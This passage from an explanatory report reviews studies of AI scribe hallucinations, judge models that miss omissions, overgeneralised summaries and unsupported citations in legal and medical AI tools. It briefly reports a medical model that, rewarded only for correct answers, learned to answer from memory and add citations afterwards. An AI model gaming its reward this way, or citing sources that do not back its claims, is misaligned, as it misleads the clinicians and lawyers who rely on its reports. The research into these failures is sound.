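A high error rate in an AI scribe's notes is less alarming if physicians' own notes have a similar one. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI and physician notes for 97 recorded appointments. They worked for Suki, the company whose scribe they were testing. The physician notes were written by specialists who had not seen the patients and worked from the same recordings and transcripts. Two reviewers assessed each note without knowing whether the scribe or a physician had written it, and reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'.

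The 20% rate may mean that physicians really add unsupported details, or that the reviewers counted ordinary medical shorthand as hallucination. The results can't show which, because the form only recorded whether a hallucination was present. The 11-point gap is more informative than either rate, because the same reviewers applied the same test to both sets of notes. But only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes, and the scribe's notes date from October 2024.

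Other comparisons of human and AI notes give mixed results. Asgari and colleagues found slightly more hallucinations in notes written by clinicians than in those written by GPT-4, but the clinicians left out less. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* describes a study in which human notes scored higher in all five test cases. In the back pain case, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes scored 20.3.

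That study used a rating scale called the PDQI-9, which covers general qualities such as organisation and usefulness. Suki's own researchers now argue that the scale can miss significant errors and omissions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. Palm and colleagues also used the scale, with a separate question about hallucinations. Their reviewers preferred the scribe's notes overall, by 47% to 39%, despite finding more hallucinations in them.

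### What an error rate needs to be usable

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of that range may come from differences in method. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that it doesn't say how the supplier should measure it. A buyer or regulator would need at least these details:

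- **The unit.** Asgari and colleagues counted sentences and Fox and colleagues counted notes, so 1.47% and 31.3% are not comparable. A rate per note should also come with the typical length of a note and the number of errors in the worst ones.
- **What counts as an error.** The supplier should say how it treats inferences, omissions and minor faults. Fox and colleagues mention a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted missing information as a fault only if it was major or critical.
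- **The reviewers and their exact instructions.** The supplier should have people check a sample of the accepted claims as well as the flagged ones, since reviewing only the flags can't show how many errors the method missed.
- **What was tested.** This includes the type of consultation, whether the scribe had a recording or a transcript, whether it had the patient's record, and the version of the software. None of the three companies in the census provided a version number, so Fox and colleagues could only date their results.
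- **A comparison with human notes.** The same reviewers should assess both, using the same rules.

Buyers could also run a test on their own consultations. Fox and colleagues have published their method, and running the models on all 565 notes cost about $530. A hospital would first need approval to share complete transcripts and notes with two AI companies. It would also need a large enough sample, because with 115 notes the confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates were ten points apart.

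## Omissions and misleading selection

A checker that starts from the claims in a text doesn't examine what the text leaves out. The invented telephone note omits the advice to call an ambulance if the pain spread to the arm, but it would pass every such check once its two errors were corrected.

Models can invent almost nothing and still leave a lot out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers each, but 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's lacked something that experts included. In 62 answers, GPT-5 also made points that the source paper supported but the experts had not mentioned. Some of the omissions may therefore reflect a different choice of what to include.

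### Building notes with known gaps

In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues followed their census of three AI scribes with a study of whether judge models can detect omissions. The study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cites three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

To test the judges, the team needed notes known to lack a particular fact. Public test collections pair each consultation with a clinician's note, which researchers usually treat as the correct answer. The team had a language model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, and it found at least one important discrepancy in every note. The British notes had 10.7 on average and the American ones 7.1. Missing facts were the most common problem. Some notes also overstated the doctor's certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a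 definite diagnosis.

The model applied a strict standard and the British notes were brief by design, so these figures are not evidence that the clinicians wrote bad notes. They do show why the notes can't serve as an answer key, since a scribe that left out an allergy would lose no marks if the clinician had left it out too.

Fox and colleagues therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. A language model listed the facts in each consultation without access to any note, and three further model reviews checked the list. When the team tested this method on consultations they had written themselves, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. They then corrected the clinicians' notes to match the new lists and made flawed copies of the corrected notes.

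The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The error is a deletion in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. Nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so the team made some copies that lacked the deleted fact entirely and others that kept a fragment of it or a full second mention elsewhere.

### How judge models did

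The team tested eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether they checked only for support or also for completeness, gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of 10, and answered once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated the flawed copy below the clean one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Four had instructions to check only for support, so the lowest omission scores are unsurprising. The four that also had to look for missing information scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on omissions.

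A hospital has no clean copy of a note to compare it with, so the team also measured how often each judge flagged a note without that comparison. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no judges that looked for missing information flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

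Changing the judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. The team's company already used a judge whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting that line didn't help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%. It flagged 12.1% of clean notes under every wording. The team also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best, but its most promising improvement disappeared on new consultations.

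These judges had to answer without reasoning first, which keeps costs down but probably understates what current models can do. When the team let one of them reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered content also rose, so the gap remained. A Gemini judge did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with an omission and under 4% of clean ones, but it also detected added content much more easily. The gap may be specific to models, since physicians in another study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

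### Why a missing fact is hard to detect

The same weakness appears outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2, although a simple program could do the task perfectly. When the team instead added lines to the poems, the three models tested found almost all of the additions.

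Their explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of its input to other parts, can act on an added line but not on a missing one. To test this, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where text was removed. Marking the gaps isn't a practical remedy either, since it requires finding them first.

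These models date from early 2025, and the task may be easy for newer ones. Even a perfect score would reveal little about clinical notes, because a good note, unlike a copy of a poem, leaves out most of what people said.

### Listing the facts first

The approach that worked best for Fox and colleagues replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with many narrow questions about whether a particular fact is present. Their full system works as follows:

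1. A language model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. A second review removes duplicates and facts the transcript doesn't support. It grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The system looks again for any fact that the judge marked as absent.
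5. It flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

For the telephone call, the list would include "the doctor told the patient to call an ambulance if the pain spread to the arm". The judge then only has to check the note for that one piece of advice. Under the team's grading rules, a missing warning of this kind is critical.

How a checker turns its verdicts on individual facts into a decision to flag a note matters as much as the list of facts. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes the share of facts a note contains, which averaged 95.3% in clean notes and 92.9% in flawed ones. On a subset of the benchmark, flagging notes whose share fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Flagging every note missing at least one critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts and with the same rate of false alarms.

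The second method uses a single prompt that the automatic rewriting program had produced. It has the model list the facts, check each one and score the note out of 10. This prompt had performed poorly when the model had no room to reason. With room to reason, the model gave most clean notes exactly 10, so the team flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
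| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its grade | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Suppose 300 of a hospital's 1,000 notes each lack one fact. At these rates, the separate steps would find 74 of the 300 and wrongly flag 19 of the other notes. The single prompt would find 111 and wrongly flag 43. Both methods would miss most of the incomplete notes. The single prompt finds more of them, but its user has to reread each flagged note against the transcript, whereas a flag from the separate steps identifies the fact to look for.

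The false alarm rates are imprecise because they rest on three and seven flags among 112 clean notes. The team also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results. The separate steps could have scored higher because they resemble the way the team built the benchmark, although a simpler fact-listing method with different prompts ranked the pairs about equally well.

Performance on real notes was less encouraging. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census had missed. With a threshold reset for these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A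 hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own notes.

Both methods also depend on the first list being complete, and models are worse at making lists than at judging them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared the two abilities in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for judging whether an item belonged on a list rose from 0.60 to 0.77, while the score for producing the items rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The system's second step can only remove facts, so it can't restore any that the first step missed.

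A search for missing facts also can't replace a check for unsupported ones. A score based on how many listed facts a note contains did poorly (0.66) on added and altered content because an invented allergy, for example, doesn't remove anything from the list. A hospital that used the separate steps would need to run both checks.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed when a note left out the main statement of a fact but mentioned the fact elsewhere. Suppose a note has nothing about penicillin under "Allergies", but the treatment plan says the doctor chose another antibiotic because of a penicillin allergy. A checker that tests whether the note mentions the allergy will correctly find that it does, but a doctor who looks only under "Allergies" will miss it.

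The benchmark used for the main results has 57 such notes. The separate steps flagged none of them and the single prompt flagged four. Without these notes, the detection rates would be about 31% and 44%.

In 55 of the 61 cases across the whole benchmark, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading from the mention the team had removed. In 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, where someone reading the whole note would probably find it. Whether this is a fault depends on how people use the note, since one could argue that a fact still in the note isn't missing. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the fact as misplaced, but they haven't tested this.

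### Importance depends on the reader's task

Good notes routinely leave out supporting facts, so any method for finding omissions has to distinguish harmful gaps from ordinary brevity. When Fox and colleagues extended their rule to flag missing supporting facts as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones.

The grades vary with the model that assigns them. Two models that graded the same details without written rules had an agreement score of only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another pair, using written rules, reached 0.66. The rules make the grading more consistent, but only because their writers decided in advance what matters.

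Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, had earlier tried to derive importance from what a doctor does with a summary. Their system lists the facts in a conversation, finds those missing from the summary of the patient's history, and has a model propose up to ten possible diagnoses. It then scores each missing fact in two ways. The first score, i, is 1 for a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other. The second, u, measures how distinctive the fact is as evidence. If it is one of n facts pointing to the same underlying process for a diagnosis, u = 1/n. The penalty for the whole summary is

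penalty = sum over all missing facts of the larger of i and u

The second score accounts for facts that seem trivial but are the only evidence for an unlikely diagnosis. In one example, a patient is tired and dizzy. Omitting her low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from the summary carries a penalty of 1, while omitting her trip to the mountains of Vermont carries a penalty of 0.1. But the trip could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks. Similarly, a fondness for iceberg lettuce matters only if the doctor suspects a *Listeria* infection.

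Doctors agreed with the system on whether a fact was missing in 80% of cases, and on its importance in 89.3%. They could already see the system's grades when they checked them, which may have raised the agreement. The method also covers only diagnosis. Leaving out the advice to call an ambulance would probably get a low penalty, because that advice isn't evidence for any diagnosis, but the rules used by Fox and colleagues would treat the omission as critical.

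Models and clinicians can differ widely over what matters in a medical answer. In a test of medical chatbots, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked three models to judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete. The models ranked complete answers above incomplete ones 49% to 66% of the time; guessing would give 50%. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read at least 90% of all answers.

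Even when a model and a clinician both labelled an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer, the clinician noted the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen. The model's output listed the lack of general safety advice and of any mention of conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Both additions are sensible, but agreement that something is missing is weak evidence that a model has found the omission that matters. A flag is much easier to assess if it names the missing fact.

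### Findings stated too broadly

A summary can also mislead by dropping the conditions attached to a finding. One medical abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" among young people with type 2 diabetes. The abstract specified the doses and the patients' other treatments, and reported no effect on body mass index. A model's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

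The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes:

- The summary applies a result to a whole category of people or things, instead of the people studied or a stated proportion of them.
- It puts a past result in the present tense, so "was associated" becomes "is associated".
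- It turns a description into a recommendation.

They counted a conclusion as broad if it had any of these features. For 100 medical abstracts, the shares of texts with a broad conclusion were:

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
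| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies might prompt a model to produce them, but they didn't test this. A setting that makes a model's output less random cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. For 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries with ones that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

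Not all of these changes do harm. One of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples is a summary that says coffee "does not significantly increase" extra heartbeats, when the study found that it did not. Many readers would accept that change of tense. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original wording and didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The rates therefore measure departures from the source, only some of which could mislead a doctor.

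Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of their models in March 2025. *Generics in science communication* (2026) later examined how people and models interpret broad scientific claims. The models rated these claims more highly than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting research, while people disliked them. This suggests that newer models still prefer broad claims, though it doesn't establish how often they overgeneralise in summaries. A judge model with the same preference could also accept overgeneralised claims too readily.

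A strict checker should flag the summary's claim about dulaglutide as unsupported, because a 26-week trial doesn't show that a drug is safe and effective in general. A more careful summary could report only that dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. That claim is fully supported, but the summary could still mislead a doctor who hoped the drug would also reduce a patient's weight, because it omits the finding that the drug didn't.

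### Detecting half-truths

Misinformation researchers call a statement a half-truth if it is partly true but leaves out something that would change its meaning. *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that people would need electronic gadgets for a census. The claim leaves out that the government would provide them.

Methods for detecting half-truths need a fuller account to compare the statement with. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) presents a benchmark that compares news previews with the complete articles. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news item with related coverage and prompts a model to identify what the item omits and why. The prompt states that the omissions are intentional. This assumption may suit propaganda, but a summary can mislead unintentionally, and the prompt may lead the model to report a motive that doesn't exist.

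Omissions are much harder to detect without a fuller account to compare against. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading public messages, giving them only the claim and some context. The models could often identify how readers would probably interpret a message and what emotions it might arouse, but they were considerably less reliable at explaining how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information.

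Omissions and misleading selection are easier to detect in clinical notes and court summaries, because the checker can use the source. Schumacher and colleagues also explored a measure that compares the possible diagnoses a model draws from the whole conversation with those it draws from the summary alone. A difference would show that the selection had changed the conclusion, even if every claim was supported. But such a test detects only changes to the decision it was designed around. Adding the ambulance advice to the telephone note might not change the list of diagnoses, though it could change what the next doctor tells the patient.

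## Whether citations support the statements they are attached to

A citation shows the reader where to find support for a statement, which can save hours of searching through a patient's record or a large body of case law. But it only helps if the cited passage supports the statement, and that depends partly on how the system attached the citation.

### Three ways to attach a citation

Most legal research tools retrieve documents that seem relevant to a question and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If a tool allows citations only to documents it has retrieved, the cited documents will exist, but they may still be the wrong ones, or the model may misread them.

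The model that writes a report may have been given only a note about a page it cites, or only the page's title. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies research systems in which some models search the web and write one-page notes, and another writes the report from those notes and a list of web addresses.

Other systems write first and look for support afterwards. The search may find a real document on the right subject that doesn't support the statement, because the statement wasn't based on it. Models can also write first and cite later when they already have search results. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trained a small medical model to search for evidence and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose by 5 percentage points, but the share of claims whose citation was missing or didn't support them rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from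 memory and add citations later. When the training rewarded a correct answer only if every claim followed from its own citations, that share fell to 4.7% and accuracy held steady. Automatic checkers judged support in both training and evaluation, so some errors may have gone undetected.

A third method is to quote the source exactly, so that software can match the quotation to it character by character. A match guarantees that the words are in the source, but not that they support the statement. A Westlaw tool, for example, generated the statement that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized "full intellectual property protection" for what players created in the online game Second Life. Those words are in the court's opinion, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant.

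### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarize how well citations work:

- citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements
- citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose a model summarizes the invented telephone call in three sentences that cite passages of the transcript. In passage A, the patient describes the tightness. Passage B contains the question about allergies and the inaudible answer. In passage C, the doctor promises to arrange an ECG.

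| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported by them? | Citations that support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The patient has had chest tightness since yesterday." | A, B | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "The doctor will arrange an ECG and advised calling an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm." | C | No, only the ECG | 1 of 1 |
| "The patient is allergic to aspirin." | B | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, and precision is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. If a citation counted only when it supported its whole sentence, precision would fall to 25%.

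In *Wyvern*, Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) avoid partly supported sentences by first splitting them into separate claims. The middle sentence then becomes two claims, both citing passage C. Recall rises to 50% (2 ÷ 4), and precision becomes 40% (2 ÷ 5).

The ambulance advice is faithful, because the doctor did give it, but its citation points to the wrong place. Low recall can therefore mean that a text is badly cited rather than unfaithful.

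### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Example | Can a link checker catch it? | How else to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The work doesn't exist | The invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited in *Mata* | Usually | Search for the work |
| The work exists but doesn't support the statement | A tool credited the US Supreme Court with a rule about fraudulent loans, but the court had decided the opposite | No | Read the work |
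| The work supports only part of the statement | The ECG and ambulance sentence | No | Compare each part with the work |
| A later decision or notice has withdrawn its authority | A tool relied on *Arturo D.*, a California ruling on car searches, and cited the case that overruled it | No | Check the later history |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links produced by ten models and research agents. It counted a link as hallucinated if the link failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links met this definition, although some of those pages may have existed without being archived.

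Most dead links can be fixed. When Rao and colleagues let three models test and replace their own links, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or websites that block automated visitors.

Legal references are harder to check, because an invented case name can come with the volume and page number of a real case. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same volume and page number. In 2023 both also briefly imported the text of *Varghese*, because the judge in *Mata* had attached it to his decision as an example of a fake.

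Lawyers use a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each case, to check whether a decision still stands. A citator rates whole cases, so a case with a favourable rating can still contain outdated statements of law. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a favourable symbol in the citator. But the answer relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. Similarly, a link to a medical paper can work even though the paper has been retracted.

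Models can do some of the checking, but they raise many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026). GPT-5, which could search for the cited cases, detected 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its flags were real errors. All five models tested struggled with the subtler kinds of error. A likely reason is that leading models tend to treat a case on the same topic as support for the statement (*Is this Citation on Point?*, 2026).

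### The test of commercial legal research tools

LexisNexis has advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has claimed that its tools avoid hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put such claims to the test. They wrote or collected 202 questions about American law and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they couldn't select questions the tools got wrong:

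- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exams.
- 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false assumption, such as that someone could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for a solar panel.

They put the questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They graded an answer "hallucinated" if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it, which they called "misgrounded". Refusals and correct answers without citations were graded "incomplete". Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, gave the same grade to 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

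| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no access to legal documents. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall rate only because it often gave no usable answer. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21%, compared with about 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

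These figures combine false answers with correct but misgrounded ones, so they don't measure how often citations are unsupported. Magesh and colleagues also counted a citation as misgrounded if the cited case was from the wrong jurisdiction or no longer good law, even if the tool had described it correctly. That standard suits lawyers, but it is stricter than checking only whether the tool described its source correctly.

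In their preprint, Magesh and colleagues found that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant cases but misread them. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

### The vendors' objections and later evidence

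The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's own practice guides, wasn't designed for researching case law. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had tested one product against a claim the company had made about another. Both criticisms were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

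Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real questions, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. LexisNexis also said its data suggested a much lower error rate than the study found. It told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that "linked" meant the reference had a hyperlink users could open. This makes its advertised guarantee very narrow. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet it by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in every answer.

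Both sets of results may be right. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and say that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Customers may ask easier questions. But the companies haven't published the data behind their figures, so outsiders can't check them.

No one seems to have publicly retested these tools on the original questions, and both companies have since released new products. The closest substitute is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored within four points of one another and did at least as well as a group of lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The published results don't include Westlaw or Lexis. At least one major vendor took part and then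 kept its results private, as Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

Individual cases show that newer tools still produce errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court criticized a lawyer for a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that Westlaw's and Lexis's tools produced reasonable-sounding text but often cited cases that didn't support it. These accounts don't establish an error rate for current products, which could be much better than the 2024 versions.

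### Medical references

Medical answers have similar problems. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, an automatic test of whether cited web pages support medical answers. One model writes a question from a medical text. The model being tested answers in two or three sentences and must cite a web source for every medical fact. The system then splits the answer into separate facts and checks them against the cited pages.

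The version published in 2025 reportedly found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the cited pages, and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o is now old, but newer models have also done badly when writing much longer texts.

### Research agents that write long reports

Research agents search the web repeatedly and write reports with dozens of citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, then had a judge model decide whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the statement. The results for four of the models were:

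| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links almost always led to real pages on the right subject, but even with Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 14, nearly a quarter of the citations didn't support their statements.

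When the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their statements fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were relevant throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine.

The method may exaggerate both the failures and the decline. If several uncited sentences came before a citation, the software applied the citation to all of them, so a model's own linking remarks could count as unsupported. Longer searches may have produced more such sentences. The judge model also marked uncertain cases as unsupported. These features probably don't explain the whole gap between relevance and support, but they make the exact percentages somewhat uncertain. The models are also several releases old.

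Checking citations after a report is written can help. Wyvern, a system built by Motetti and colleagues, compares each claim in a finished report with summaries of its cited sources. If the summaries don't support the claim, Wyvern checks the full documents, and if they don't support it either, it corrects or deletes the claim. Its citation recall was up to 2.3 times that of three other report-writing systems, and its citation precision was up to 1.6 times theirs. The check may account for only part of these gains, because the systems differed in other ways and one of the two models that evaluated the reports, DeepSeek-V3, also ran parts of Wyvern.

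### Whether citations create unearned trust

Many researchers worry that citations make readers trust a text whether or not the citations support it. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages "may create a false sense of trust", but they didn't test this on readers. Magesh and colleagues make a similar argument about the *Reynolds* citation, which made an outdated answer look reliable.

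Mike Dahn, the head of product management for Westlaw, argues by contrast in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, because lawyers notice it when they read the cited case. Before Westlaw launched its AI tool, lawyers told the company they would never trust an AI answer without checking it. On this view, citations reduce misplaced trust by making answers easier to check.

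Lawyers' stated intentions are weak evidence of what they do under pressure. The lawyer in *Farris* had left the checking to staff. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several court filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. But such cases don't show how common this is, or whether the same people would have been more careful if the text had no citations. Experiments that show readers both sound and unsound citations are a better test.

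Dahn also concedes that even if only 1% of answers contained errors, lawyers would still have to check all of them. Lawyers can check a published judgment, but the hospital doctor can't play the recording of the telephone call, so a citation beside "Allergic to aspirin" would only make the line look better supported than it is.

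## What professionals catch when they check a draft against its source

Hospitals and law firms often respond to concerns about unsupported text by saying that a qualified person reviews every draft. *For the record* found that studies of AI scribes also treat the software's notes as drafts for a clinician to correct. The protection this gives depends on how many errors the reviewer finds, which few experiments have measured.

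### What reviewing a draft involves

A doctor who reads the invented telephone note only to see whether it makes sense will find nothing wrong. To find all its faults, the doctor has to check each line against the call, then check the call for anything the note left out. A doctor with a full clinic will probably compare the note with memory instead. There may also be no recording to check, because scribes differ in how long they keep recordings and transcripts, and some delete them automatically.

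Careful reading is harder to sustain when errors are rare. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, only about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain a major error. A doctor who checks every line will therefore usually find nothing important and may conclude that the effort is wasted.

Time pressure can also leave the person signing a draft little chance to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief that contained invented authorities and reached the local lawyer at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

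### Full documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested how the evidence that reviewers see affects the errors they catch. They gave 162 Americans from the general public 15 answers each about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and the participants knew that an AI system had produced them. About 30% were plausible but incorrect answers that the team had asked a model to write.

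One group could open and search the whole article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The last group saw only an explanation from a language model. The team told this group that a different AI would explain whether each answer was correct, but actually instructed the model to justify the answer.

| Evidence shown | Time per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
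| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 83.1% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% | 80.8% |

The two rejection rates are estimates based on each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. If 30% of answers are wrong and d is the share of wrong answers that people reject, then

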